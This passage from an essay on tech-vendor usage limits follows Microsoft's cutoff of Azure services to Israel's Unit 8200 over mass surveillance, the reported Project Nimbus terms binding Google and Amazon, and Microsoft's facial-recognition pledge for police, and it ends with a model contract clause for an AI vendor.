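Microsoft has enforced its own usage limit against a foreign military, Israel's. In May 2025, the company announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, which applied to the ministry as to other customers (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see what the ministry did on its own servers or in other companies' clouds.

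On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) identified it as Unit 8200, an intelligence unit whose system collected millions of calls a day.

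Smith based the decision on a principle that does not depend on any country's law. In the memo, quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that Microsoft does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". If Microsoft had banned only surveillance that Israeli law forbids, the unit could have replied that the state had authorized its work, and Microsoft would have had to argue with the Israeli government about Israeli security law. WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025) mentions that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands, so Dutch or EU law might have helped, but that argument would also have taken time.

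Microsoft stated in August that its standard terms prohibit this kind of storage, but the contract text was less clear. Its acceptable use policy, at least in the June 2026 version, does not mention mass surveillance. Its code of conduct restricts tracking but covers only AI services. For plain storage, Microsoft would probably have had to rely on a broader term, such as the ban on violating "the rights of others", and Israel could have disputed that the ban applied.

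Microsoft also needed help to find the breach. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft cut off only some of the ministry's services, and Amnesty International pointed out that it still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

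### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a contract called Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the contract bars both companies from cutting off or restricting the government's use of their services, even if that use breaks the companies' terms. They also reported that Israel's finance ministry understood the deal to allow nearly any use that Israeli law permits. If so, Israel obtained an "any lawful use" clause that depends on laws its own parliament writes, and a promise that the vendors won't suspend the service. Google has maintained that the ministries agree to its usual terms, which is hard to reconcile with the report unless the contract overrides those terms.

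Two cases can't establish that Microsoft could act because of its contract and that Google and Amazon cannot because of theirs. Microsoft acted after a detailed newspaper investigation and months of protest by its own employees, and it might have acted under weaker terms. Google and Amazon might have kept serving the same customers even without the reported ban, since there is no public sign that either company tried to cut off an Israeli unit and was prevented by its contract. The customers may also have used Microsoft's services differently from Google's and Amazon's.

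The Microsoft case shows that a vendor can enforce its own limit against a foreign military in about seven weeks, without going to court. If the reports about Nimbus are right, a government with enough bargaining power can prevent such enforcement in advance. Neither case shows that a vendor's refusal reduces surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands soon after the first article and planned to store it with Amazon.

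The comparison with the Department also has limits. Microsoft ran the services on its own cloud and could switch them off, which Anthropic could not do with Claude on the Department's systems. Israel also has less power over an American company than the US government does. It can stop buying from Microsoft, but it can't invoke the Defense Production Act or tell American defense contractors to avoid Microsoft's products. A government that writes its own surveillance law has an advantage under a clause tied to that law, wherever its supplier is based. But a supplier that insists on a restriction independent of the law has more to fear from its home government than from a foreign one.

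### A ban that lasts until a law arrives

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law, grounded in human rights, to govern it. The pledge worked in the opposite way to a clause tied to outside law, because it banned all such sales until a law took effect and then left the matter to that law. It therefore restricted Microsoft most while no national law governed the technology, which is when a clause tied to outside law is least useful.

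A pledge that lasts only until a national law passes can end too easily. If Congress let the police search for any face in any database as long as they kept a log, the pledge would end even though the law restricted almost nothing. Microsoft's condition about human rights guarded against this, but it left the company to decide whether a law was good enough.

By April 2025, when Microsoft published the code of conduct described above, Congress had not passed such a law and the company had turned the pledge into a contract term. Quartz reported that an earlier code for OpenAI's models on Azure banned facial recognition "by or for" US police departments. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition*, Microsoft had also banned real-time recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, for police anywhere in the world.

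The 2025 code keeps both bans and does not mention a national law, so a new federal statute would not lift them. Microsoft would have to change the code, which it can do at any time. The ban on facial recognition for US police covers only state and local departments, not federal agencies such as the FBI. However, the code separately requires most customers to get Microsoft's approval before identifying people by their faces.

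An AI vendor could adapt the 2020 pledge for a government contract:

> The customer shall not use the model for bulk analysis of purchased location records of people in the United States until a federal statute that specifically regulates such analysis takes effect.

This fits Amodei's complaint that the law is outdated. It also partly answers the Department's objection to private companies setting limits, because the company's ban would last only until Congress decided for itself. But the Department would have to give up a use that is largely lawful today, and Hegseth's memorandum rules out giving it up. The wait could also be long, since the House's 2024 bill on such purchases never got a vote in the Senate.
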